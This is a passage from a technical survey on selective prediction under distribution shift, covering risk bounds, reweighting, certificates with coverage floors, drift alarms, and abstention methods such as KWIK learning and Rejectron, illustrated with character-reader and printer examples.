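Suppose the character reader answers crisp, faded and smudged characters under a certificate with a 9% ceiling, and its true selective risk is 8.7%. Then the printer runs low on ink, and the mix changes from 25% of each type to 10% crisp, 20% faded, 40% smudged and 30% damaged. The reader still answers the same three groups and misreads the same share of each. Its coverage drops only from 75% to 70%, but its joint error rises from 6.5% to 9.1%. Its selective risk is therefore 13%.

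### Two worst-case bounds

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is *e*, a share *e* of the probability has moved, and it may have moved anywhere. Suppose the model has selective risk *r* and coverage *c* on the calibration distribution. Then its selective risk in use is at most

$$R = r + \frac{e}{c},$$

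as long as *R* is no more than 1.

In the proof, each input scores 1 − *R* if the model answers it wrongly, −*R* if it answers correctly, and 0 if it abstains. On the calibration distribution, the average score is *rc* − *Rc*, which equals −*e*. The highest and lowest scores differ by 1, so moving a share *e* of the probability can raise the average by at most *e*, to zero. In deployment, the average score is the joint error minus *R* times the coverage, so if it is at most zero, selective risk is at most *R*. The worst case occurs when a share *e* of all inputs changes from correct answers to wrong ones and coverage stays the same.

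The table shows the result for a certified risk of 1% and a distance of 5%.

| Coverage | Worst selective risk | Worst joint error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 7.25% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 51% | 5.1% |

The worst case gets worse as the model abstains more, because the same 5% of inputs makes up a larger share of the answers. At about 5% coverage, every answer could be wrong, although joint error never rises by more than 5 points at any coverage. A team that abstains heavily to reach a very low error rate therefore depends more on the calibration data staying representative than a team that answers almost everything.

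Rabanser and Papernot give a related bound that doesn't divide by coverage. It limits the effect of a shift on the gap between a classifier and its ideal curve to the largest change in the average of any function in some class. For functions with values between 0 and 1, that change is at most *e*. If *e* is 5 points, the bound would let the gap widen by at most 5 points at 10% coverage. Selective risk can rise by 50 points at that coverage, so the bound can't hold as printed for such functions.

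A different bound applies if the inputs' frequencies change but the chance of error on each input doesn't. Joint error adds up, over all the inputs the model answers, each input's frequency times its chance of error. If no input becomes more than *B* times as frequent, no term in this sum grows by more than a factor of *B*, and neither does the total. Dividing by the new coverage *c′* gives

$$\text{selective risk in use} \le \frac{B\,r\,c}{c'}.$$

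With *r* = 1%, *c* = 80% and *B* = 5, joint error can rise from 0.8% to 4%. Selective risk is then at most 5% if coverage stays at 80%, and at most 10% if coverage falls to 40%. The bound therefore loosens when a model abstains more often after a shift, even though the extra abstentions may make it look as if the model is handling the shift well.

For the printer that ran low on ink, the total variation distance is 20%, so the first formula allows a selective risk of up to 35%. Smudged characters became 1.6 times as common, the largest increase of any group, so the frequency bound is 1.6 × 6.5%/70%, or 14.9%, which is close to the true 13%. The frequency bound is tighter here because it assumes the machine reads each kind of character as well as before, whereas the total variation bound also allows for the machine getting worse at reading them.

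Even the frequency bound can be pessimistic, because changing how often inputs occur can't push selective risk above the highest chance of error on any input the model accepts. If the reader answered only crisp and faded characters, its selective risk would stay at or below 5% for any mix of the four groups. A machine that followed Chow's rule with the true probabilities would therefore keep its selective risk below its threshold however the frequencies changed. An ordinary certificate doesn't offer this protection because it limits only an average. The separate thresholds that Salem and colleagues set for easy, medium and hard questions provide some of it.

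### What can change, and what unlabelled inputs reveal

Labels are expensive, but a system in use collects unlabelled inputs for free. How much they reveal depends on the kind of change.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same | What unlabelled inputs reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequencies of inputs | More smudged characters | The chance of each class, given the input | The new frequencies and the new coverage |
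| Frequencies of classes | Many more 8s than 3s | The appearance of each class | The new class frequencies, if the model's confusion rates are known |
| The list of classes | Greek letters among the digits | The appearance of the old classes | The arrival of unfamiliar inputs, if they look different |
| The labelling rule | Loan applicants with the same records default more often | The inputs | Nothing |

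A change in class frequencies can make errors more likely without changing the machine's confidence. Suppose a certain mark is a 3 with probability 95% and an 8 with probability 5% when the two digits are equally common. If 8s become nine times as common as 3s, the odds in favour of a 3 fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 9, and the chance that "3" is wrong rises from 5% to 32%, even though the mark looks the same. This is not a covariate shift, because the probability that the mark is a 3 has changed as well as how often the mark appears. The frequency bound still holds if *B* is the largest factor by which any class's frequency increases. The distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged, so the probability of each combination of input and class grows by at most that factor.

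The team can estimate the new class frequencies from the model's answers. Suppose the model labels 10% of 3s as 8s and 10% of 8s as 3s. If it now labels 82% of characters as 8s, the true share *p* of 8s satisfies 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.82, so *p* is 90%. With more classes, the method requires solving a system of linear equations. This method, called black-box shift estimation, fails if the appearance of the classes has also changed.

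Nothing similar works for a changed labelling rule. If applicants with the same income and history start to default more often in a recession, the bank's model still gives them the same scores. The total variation bound covers this case in principle, but the bank can't estimate *e* until it sees who repays.

### Reweighting the calibration data

When only the frequencies of inputs have changed, the team can correct for the change with importance weighting. Each calibration example gets a weight *w(x)*, which is the frequency of input *x* in use divided by its frequency in the calibration distribution. The weighted estimate of selective risk is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers.

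Suppose the character reader's calibration set has 1,000 characters, 250 from each group. After the ink runs low, the weights are 0.4 for crisp, 0.8 for faded, 1.6 for smudged and 1.2 for damaged. If the machine answers the first three groups and errs at its true rates, its wrong answers have a total weight of 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 12.5 + 1.6 × 50 = 91. All its answers have a total weight of 100 + 200 + 400 = 700, so the weighted estimate of selective risk is 13%, which is correct. To get back under its 9% ceiling, the machine could answer only 36% of the smudged characters, reducing its coverage to 45%.

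The method needs accurate weights and a labelling rule that stays the same. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a mistake on an example with a weight of 5 counts as five mistakes. This loss of precision is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the weights above, 1,000 examples give about as much precision as 833 unweighted ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, found that for selective prediction the weights of the accepted examples matter more than the overall effective sample size. In 640 simulated shifts, the number of labelled examples needed for a certificate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of the spread of the accepted examples' weights, and 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. A second family of simulations gave less clear evidence,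 partly because many of those runs never reached a certificate.

Every kind of input in use must also occur in the calibration distribution, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Liu and colleagues calculate what share of unfamiliar inputs makes a certificate impossible. Suppose the model must answer at least 60% of inputs with at most 10% of the answers wrong, and a share *q* of inputs belongs to kinds that the calibration distribution never produces. Familiar inputs make up only 1 − *q* of all inputs, so the unfamiliar inputs that the model answers must make up at least 0.6 − (1 − *q*). The calibration data cannot rule out that all of those answers are wrong. At 60% coverage, wrong answers may make up at most 6% of all inputs, so *q* can be at most 46%. This limit is a best case, because it assumes that the model makes no errors on familiar inputs and can tell which inputs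 are unfamiliar.

### Certifying risk and coverage after a shift

The 60% minimum in that example is a coverage floor. Liu and colleagues ask for a certificate that, on the inputs in use, selective risk is at most α and coverage is at least a floor β. If the data don't support both bounds, the procedure doesn't issue a certificate. Yu and Liu's joint certificate gives similar guarantees, but only when the distribution stays the same.

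To check the coverage guarantee, the team runs the model on unlabelled inputs from the new distribution and counts how many it answers. Checking the risk guarantee requires labelled calibration examples and weights that adapt them to the new distribution, neither of which is needed to check coverage.

How many examples it needs depends on how close the floor is to the highest coverage at which the model can meet the ceiling. Call the difference between the two the slack, *s*. Let κ be the amount by which the chance of error exceeds α on the last inputs that the model could accept before reaching that highest coverage. If the team knows the exact weights, then up to constants and logarithms it needs

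$$n \approx \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2} \text{ labelled and } m \approx \frac{\beta}{s^2} \text{ unlabelled examples.}$$

For the character reader with the original mix and a ceiling of 5%, the highest coverage is 56.7%, and the last inputs it accepts are smudged, so κ is 15 points. The formulas give about 5,000 labelled and 110 unlabelled examples for a floor of 50%, and about 88,000 and 2,000 for a floor of 55%. These are poor estimates of the actual numbers because the formulas omit constants, but the comparison shows that certifying the last few points of coverage takes by far the most examples, most of them labelled. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the number of labelled examples grew almost exactly with the inverse square of the slack, as the formula predicts.

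They also prove that no valid procedure can do better than these rates, for ceilings between 20% and 90% and floors up to 60%. The proof for the labelled examples uses a case with no shift, so the need for those examples comes from the coverage floor and would exist even if the distribution never changed.

### When the weights are unknown

In practice, a team has to estimate the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if the team knows only that no input becomes more than *B* times as frequent, it sometimes cannot estimate them well enough, however much data it collects.

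The proof sets both the error ceiling and the coverage floor at 50%. Suppose, as an illustration, that the character reader receives text in a huge number of typefaces, grouped in pairs. In each pair, the machine's error rate is slightly above 50% on one typeface and slightly below 50% on the other. After the shift, one typeface in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other half as common. If the easier typeface becomes more common in every pair, the machine can meet the error ceiling at up to 75% coverage. If the harder one does, the machine can't meet the ceiling at any coverage of 50% or more.

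To tell these cases apart, the team has to know which typeface in a pair is harder and which has become more common. Labelled calibration data can show the first and unlabelled new data the second, but the team needs both for the same pair. With enough pairs, the team almost never has a labelled example and a new input from the same pair, so the two cases produce data that look the same. A procedure that rarely issues a false certificate when the harder typefaces become more common must then often refuse a certificate when the easier ones do. More data doesn't solve the problem, because any amount of data is too little if there are enough typefaces.

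This is a worst case, and real shifts are probably much less intricate. But it means that a certificate based on estimated weights needs some further assumption about the shift. Liu and colleagues assume that the team can divide the inputs in advance into a fixed number of cells, and that all inputs within a cell become more or less common by the same factor. The team then estimates one weight per cell. (Some methods avoid weights altogether and give guarantees under arbitrary shift by abstaining wherever plausible hypotheses disagree.)

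The algorithm splits the labelled and unlabelled data in half and uses one half of each to estimate the weights. With the other half of the labelled data, it subtracts α from the loss of each accepted example, multiplies the result by the example's weight, and computes an upper confidence bound on the average. A threshold passes the risk test only if this bound is far enough below zero to allow for errors in the weights. The algorithm uses the remaining unlabelled data to compute a lower bound on coverage for a second test. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed coverage.

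To test this, Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 settings, 256 at each of four shift intensities, and ran each at least 1,000 times. They compared their algorithm with a version that used the exact weights and with several methods that lack the double guarantee. They counted a violation whenever a method certified a threshold that broke the risk ceiling or the coverage floor.

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with significantly too many violations |
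| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Protection against the worst possible weights | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Certificate without a coverage floor | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates with no safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |

The counts for the last three methods don't show how often they exceeded the error ceiling, since a method that doesn't guarantee a coverage floor can fall below it without making too many errors. The more important result is the drop from 583 settings to 8. In one setting, the version with exact weights always issued a certificate once it had 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Liu and colleagues caution that the versions also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole 64-fold difference. Certificates also became much rarer as the number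 of cells grew. With about a million examples, the algorithm issued one every time with 4 cells, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16.

With few cells, the frequencies of the inputs within each cell are less likely to all change by the same factor. Liu and colleagues tested a case where they don't, by making the riskier inputs within each cell more common. The algorithm then issued false certificates, and the data it used could not have revealed the problem.

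They also tested the algorithm on real questions. The calibration data came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the new inputs came from NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. The ceiling on the error rate was 10%, and the floor on the share of questions answered was 60%. The algorithm issued no certificate in any of the 1,000 runs for either Llama-3-8B or the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels for 4,212 NewsQA questions later showed that neither model could have met both limits. Within a 10% error rate, Llama could have answered about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even with a ceiling of 20%, DeepSeek could have answered only 53%. The method without a safety margin issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, although the true error rate was 28%.

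The refusals are weak evidence for the algorithm, though, because it certified only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings and might well have refused on an easy problem too. The team also can't tell from a refusal whether it needs more data or a better model. Here the team needed thousands of labels from the new distribution to find out, enough to compute an ordinary certificate without weights.

### Measured failures

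In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail when a team does not correct for a shift. They studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as those that sort customers' messages by topic. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science. They then certified thresholds with Learn then Test at δ = 0.1, using data from these tasks and, for some rules, two further datasets that stood in for a shift.

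The tests covered nine shifted environments. Three were new domains: bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 topics, and the MMLU exam. Two changed the frequencies of the news topics, and one mixed in requests that fit none of the listed intents, with "none of the above" as an option. The other three reordered the options, reworded them or added a near-duplicate. Three training runs per model gave 27 tests of each rule. The table counts the tests in which the share of wrong answers exceeded the 10% target.

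| Rule | 0.6B model: failures / coverage | 4B model: failures / coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest probability, certified threshold | 15 / 43% | 5 / 56% |
| Conformal sets, answer if one option remains | 14 / 54% | 9 / 74% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 / 38% | 3 / 56% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 / 33% | 6 / 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 / 33% | 2 / 53% |

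If the certificates had held in these environments, each rule with a certified threshold would have failed in at most 2.7 of 27 tests on average. The better rules come close to that, but the counts are rough because all nine tests in a training run share the same model and calibration data, so failures tend to occur together. For example, five of SHIFT-JEV's six failures with the larger model came from a single run. Saeed and colleagues found the rule in the last row by analysing the results afterwards, and they say it needs confirmation.

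With the smaller model, the largest probability failed three times as often as the learned uncertainty score, although the same procedure certified both and the two scores ranked inputs almost equally well within each environment. This is probably because a probability of 80% means something different with 4 options than with 77, so a threshold that is safe for one task may be unsafe for another. The learned score takes the number of options into account. Only the ranking matters when the inputs don't shift, but after a shift the scale of the score matters too, because the threshold is applied to inputs it was not chosen for.

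At a target of 5%, SHIFT-JEV had no failures with either model, but only because it answered so few of the shifted inputs, 0% with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. Abstaining more also wouldn't have kept errors low in every environment. On the banking requests and the financial tweets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of its answers wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in.

The most revealing test removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. SHIFT-JEV still answered about 60% of these questions with either model. The question text was unchanged, so it didn't look unfamiliar, and the model was often confident in one of the remaining options.

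Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at increasing severity. They also used Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. In both cases, the accuracy of the accepted answers was further below the ideal curve than without the shift, and on CIFAR-10 the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

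However, a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking has become worse. When the ink runs low, the character reader still ranks the four groups perfectly, but its gap at 70% coverage grows from 7.9 to 13 points because the new mix contains more characters that nobody could rank any better. The experiments do show that accepted answers became less reliable at the same coverage, which matters more to someone relying on them.

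### What drift alarms catch and miss

A team that can't correct for a shift may still be able to detect it. Saeed and colleagues tested alarms on simulated streams of 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 inputs that were partly or entirely shifted. They set each alarm so that it should go off in at most 5% of streams without a shift. Two of the alarms keep a running total of unusual values, one for the input's distance from familiar inputs and the other for the model's largest probability. Another compares how often the model has recently chosen each option with how often it normally does. The table shows the share of streams that set off each alarm when all of the last 200 inputs were shifted, for the smaller and the larger model.

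| Alarm based on | New domain | New classes | Class frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Largest probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Predicted classes | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

New domains and new classes were easy to detect, often within a dozen inputs. Changes in class frequencies didn't affect the distance or probability alarms, because each input still looked ordinary on its own. The alarm based on predicted classes detected nearly all of these changes after about 36 inputs, but with the larger model it also went off in 10% of streams without a shift, twice the intended rate.

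After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold, which helped in most environments, but often not enough. On MMLU, the switch reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. MMLU questions resemble the school science questions in the calibration data, and the models are often confident in their wrong answers, so a stricter threshold removes too few mistakes. In the environment with unlisted intents, the switch increased the smaller model's share of failing streams from 20% to 38%. It reduced coverage from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers more reliable.

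The changes in class frequencies that most alarms missed were among the less harmful. Before any switch, the error rate on those streams averaged between 5% and 9%, within the target. An alarm measures how different the inputs are, which may not predict well how many more errors the model makes.

None of these alarms can detect a changed labelling rule, because they use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which a new rule doesn't change. To detect one, the team needs fresh labels for inputs that the model answered. Labels only for inputs on which it abstained don't directly measure selective risk. If the team labels a random sample of recent answers, the exact binomial bound works again. For example, 15 errors in 500 labelled answers would give a bound of about 4.6% at δ = 0.05.

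Thresholds computed from small samples can still be misleading. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on labelled data from each new environment, then used 160 further labelled examples per environment to compute new thresholds. This worked well for the requests with unlisted intents, where the models answered 45% and 67% of inputs with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. Neither model could answer any of the banking requests. For the financial tweets, the smaller model answered 5 of 400 and got 2 wrong, and the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong.

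## Abstaining when plausible hypotheses disagree

A confidence threshold works only if the model is less confident on the inputs it gets wrong. This may not hold after a shift. SHIFT-JEV, for example, answered most of the questions whose correct option was missing. A learner can also abstain without using a confidence score. It keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers an input only if all of those rules agree.

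### Perfect selective classification

Suppose a printer jams on any sheet of paper thicker than some unknown limit. A team tests 99 sheets. The thickest sheet that feeds measures 0.20 mm, and the thinnest that jams measures 0.21 mm. The limit must lie between them, so the team can answer "feeds" for any sheet up to 0.20 mm and "jams" for any sheet from 0.21 mm without ever being wrong. It abstains on sheets between those two thicknesses.

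The team will rarely need to abstain if the next sheet comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The next sheet falls in the gap only if, among all 100 sheets including itself, it is the thickest that feeds or the thinnest that jams. Each of the 100 was equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is at most 2%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this method for any class of hypotheses (candidate rules for labelling inputs). The hypotheses that classify every training example correctly form the version space. If the true rule belongs to the class and the labels are correct, the true rule is in the version space. Wherever all hypotheses in the version space agree, their answer is therefore correct, so the selective risk is exactly zero. This holds for every training sample, so the guarantee has no failure probability.

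The argument also doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so covariate shift can make the method abstain more but can't cause errors. A changed labelling rule or a single wrong training label can cause them. For example, if the true limit is 0.208 mm and someone records a 0.203 mm sheet as jamming, the method will wrongly answer "jams" at 0.205 mm.

No method that guarantees zero error can answer more inputs than one that abstains only when hypotheses in the version space disagree. If two of these hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

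How much the method answers depends on the class. For a finite class of |*F*| hypotheses and *m* training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{|F|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing 90% coverage takes about 7,000 examples. A classifier that must always answer needs only about 100 to guarantee at most 10% error, because its bound contains the logarithm of |*F*| instead of |*F*|. Some classes need the larger number. For example, if each hypothesis marks a different single input as positive, a negative example rules out at most one hypothesis, and the method must abstain on every input that could still be the positive one.

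For infinite hypothesis classes, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and a straight line between the arcs separates the two classes. At any point on the right arc that isn't in the training set, the tangent has the rest of the right arc on one side and the left arc on the other. Moving the tangent slightly one way or the other changes the point's label without changing any training label. The hypotheses in the version space therefore disagree about every new point, however large the training set is.

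This is a worst case. If the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, the guaranteed coverage for straight-line classifiers approaches 100% as the training set grows. The method is also practical for these classifiers. It adds the new input to the training set once with each label and abstains if a line can separate the classes both times, so it doesn't have to list the version space.

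### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, kept the ban on errors but let an adversary choose the inputs. They had in mind agents that learn by exploring, whose actions affect which inputs they see. In their KWIK framework, inputs arrive one at a time. The learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", and after an "I don't know" it receives the correct answer. A run fails if any answer is wrong, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner's performance is measured by the largest number of times it might have to output "I don't know".

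For a finite class of |*H*| hypotheses with noise-free labels, the learner can again answer only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. Each time it abstains, it receives a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one particular patron is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner abstains at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 abstentions.

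But an adversary can make learning very slow. If the printer's limit has 1,000 possible values, someone trying to find it quickly would need to test about ten sheets. An adversary can choose sheets that each rule out only one value, forcing 999 abstentions. If thickness can take any value, there is no limit on the number of abstentions.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates KWIK to Chow's rule with an infinite penalty for errors and a finite penalty for abstentions. These penalties lower Chow's threshold on the chance of error to zero.

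Allowing even one error greatly reduces the maximum number of abstentions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum proposed a learner that counts the remaining hypotheses favouring each label. It answers with the majority if the minority has fewer than √|*H*| members, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least √|*H*| hypotheses, and a wrong answer leaves fewer than √|*H*|. A refined version abstains at most about √(2|*H*|) times. For a million hypotheses, permitting one error reduces the maximum from 999,999 abstentions to about 1,400, and permitting two reduces it to about 300.

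### Why the selection function has to see the new inputs

A classifier that makes a few errors has a different weakness. Suppose the printer team stops abstaining and answers "feeds" for sheets thinner than 0.205 mm and "jams" for thicker ones, while the true limit is 0.208 mm. Sheets between 0.205 and 0.208 mm are rare, so the error rate is low. But someone who finds one such sheet can send the team thousands of copies, and then almost every answer is wrong.

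*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary can defeat any selection function fixed in advance, unless the function accepts no errors. However good the confidence score is, the adversary needs to find only one accepted mistake and can then repeat it. Spammers, for example, produce endless variants of an explicit image that gets past a filter. Errors can also repeat without an adversary. A lung-scan classifier trained before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID-19 in thousands of patients with similar scans.

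The repetition also makes the problem easy to notice, because many near-identical inputs stand out in a region with no training examples, even if each one looks ordinary. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the selection function after collecting a batch of unlabelled new inputs.

One example is an interval on a line. Suppose a sheet feeds only if its thickness lies between two unknown limits. If some training sheets fed properly, the only uncertain regions are the two gaps between the sheets that fed and the nearest ones that jammed, so abstaining there gives zero errors. If every training sheet jammed, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring thicknesses, and a perfect selective classifier would have to abstain in all these gaps.

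Goldwasser and colleagues instead predict "jams" everywhere except in gaps that contain more than *k* new sheets, where they abstain. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so they make at most *k* errors.

This example also suggests how much data the approach needs. With *n* training sheets and *n* new ones, errors make up at most *k*/*n* of the new sheets. Fewer than *n*/*k* gaps can contain more than *k* new sheets, and an average gap holds about 1/*n* of the old distribution, so the method rejects about 1/*k* of old sheets. Setting *k* to √*n* makes both fractions 1/√*n*, or about 1% with 10,000 sheets of each kind. The rejection rate can be several times higher if the crowded gaps are the widest ones.

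### Rejectron

The general version of this problem is PQ learning, named after the old distribution *P* and the new distribution *Q*. The learner receives labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled inputs from *Q*, and the same unknown rule labels both. With probability at least 1 − δ, its selective classifier must satisfy

$$\Pr_P(\text{abstain}) + \Pr_Q(\text{answer and err}) \le \varepsilon.$$

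The definition limits joint error on the new distribution and rejections on the old one. It can't limit rejections on the new distribution, because the new inputs may have nothing in common with the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows with *n* training examples and *n* new inputs:

1. Train a classifier *h* that makes no errors on the training examples.
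2. Look for another hypothesis *c* in the class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If *c* disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use *h* to answer all inputs that remain.

The search in step 2 is an ordinary training problem on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains *n* + 1 copies of each training example with its usual label, and one copy of each accepted new input with the opposite of *h*'s prediction as its label. Disagreeing with *h* on one training example therefore adds more errors than disagreeing with it on all the new inputs could remove.

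The true rule agrees with *h* on the training examples, so step 2 could have chosen it. When the algorithm stops, the true rule can disagree with *h* on at most a share ε of the new inputs, because otherwise the algorithm would have continued. Joint error on the batch is therefore at most ε, even though the batch is unlabelled. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron's selection function is made from these few hypotheses and accepts every training example, so it will usually accept most future inputs from *P*.

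Unlike perfect selective classification, Rejectron ignores most disagreements in the version space and abstains only where a disagreement affects many of the new inputs. It can therefore guarantee high coverage on the old distribution for infinite classes, including the straight-line classifiers on the two arcs.

The same guarantee on the batch holds when an adversary who knows *h* and the algorithm replaces any number of ordinary inputs. Rejectron also rejects few of the inputs that the adversary leaves unchanged.

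### How much data it takes

The bound depends on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of old inputs and has a joint error of at most 2ε* on new ones, where

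$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals with δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples of each kind give limits of 13% on rejections and 26% on joint error. A million of each cut these limits to 1.5% and 3.1%. Ignoring logarithms, the limits shrink as √(*d*/*n*), whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves a rate of *d*/*n*.

They also proved that some problems allow no better rate. To see why, suppose a machine has to recognise which 100 of 1,000 rare symbols are currency signs, and they could be any 100. Each of the 1,000 symbols makes up one character in 10,000 in the old text, while the new text consists only of these symbols, all equally common.

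After 10,000 labelled characters, the machine has not seen about 370 of the symbols, some 37 of which are currency signs. If it abstains on unseen symbols, it rejects 3.7% of the old text, and if it instead answers "not currency" for all of them, it gets 3.7% of the new text wrong. Mixing the two strategies doesn't lower the sum of the rejection rate on old text and the error rate on new text, and neither does more unlabelled text. Without a shift, answering "not currency" would get only 0.37% of the text wrong.

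### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits joint error, so the team has to divide that limit by the coverage on the new inputs to limit selective risk. With a joint error limit of 3% and coverage of 10%, up to 30% of the answers could be wrong.

Coverage on the new distribution depends on how far it is from the old one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

$$\Pr_Q(\text{abstain}) \le \Pr_P(\text{abstain}) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

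where TV is the total variation distance. They also proved a limit that is often tighter. Among inputs that are at most *B* times as frequent as before, the abstentions make up at most *B* times the old rejection rate. When the printer ran low on ink, the distance was 20% and *B* was 1.6. A selection function that rejected 1% of the old characters would therefore reject at most 21% of the new ones by the first limit and 1.6% by the second. But if the two distributions don't overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the model may reject everything.

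The method also needs a batch of new inputs to determine which to answer, so it suits systems that process inputs in batches. A filter that has to answer immediately could rerun the algorithm each night and flag earlier answers for inspection. For lung scans, finding a suspicious cluster could be useful even weeks late.

The guarantee also requires the labelling rule to stay the same, so it would no longer hold if, for example, the law changed what counts as an illegal image.

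Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining can be unfair. Commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs were much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. PQ learning might instead abstain more often on dark-skinned faces, which can also do harm. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data in such cases, or not using machine learning at all.

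### Repeated letters

To test the idea, Goldwasser and colleagues used images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 training examples of each. They built two test sets, and half of each was ordinary letters from the same source. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the second set, an adversary found one image of each letter that the classifier misread and added 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel.

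They ran a simplified one-round method, which trains a second model to distinguish new inputs from training inputs and rejects those that look new. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it accepted from either test set. For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, which learns its selection function without seeing any new inputs. Its error rate was 0.81% on the capitals and 76.78% on the adversary's set. The second figure probably covers only the repeated letters, since ordinary letters made up half of that set and SelectiveNet made almost no errors on them.

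The comparison shows the weakness of a fixed selection function but is only weak evidence for Rejectron, because thousands of near-identical images are easy to tell apart from ordinary handwriting and the simplified method lacks Rejectron's guarantee.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

All of these guarantees assume that some hypothesis in the class is always right. Suppose the best one errs on a share η of inputs under both distributions. When the distribution doesn't shift, ordinary learning can get close to an error rate of η. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in PQ learning, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%.

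Rejectron's own guarantee is much weaker. Even with unlimited data, it allows a joint error of 2√(2η) + 2η and a rejection rate of 4√(2η). For η = 1%, the joint error can be as high as 30% and the rejection rate as high as 57%. This is a serious limitation, because a classifier with 99% accuracy would count as excellent in most applications.

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove a better guarantee for many classes when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. If the best hypothesis errs on 1% of inputs from both the training distribution and the new one, and the model may reject 20% of inputs from the training distribution, its joint error on new inputs is at most about 11%. Halving the permitted rejection rate nearly doubles this bound.

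Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the artificial dataset, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, without assumptions about the training distribution, accepting or rejecting the whole batch of new inputs at once is essentially as hard as deciding input by input. For linear classifiers, they found an efficient algorithm that works if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the new inputs.

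### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to tasks with many steps, such as driving, where the learner needs a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The learner has an expert's demonstrations from a training environment, including the actions. From the new environment it has recordings of the same expert without the actions, much as dashcam footage shows where a car went but not how the driver moved the wheel. The new environment may respond to actions differently, as an icy road does.

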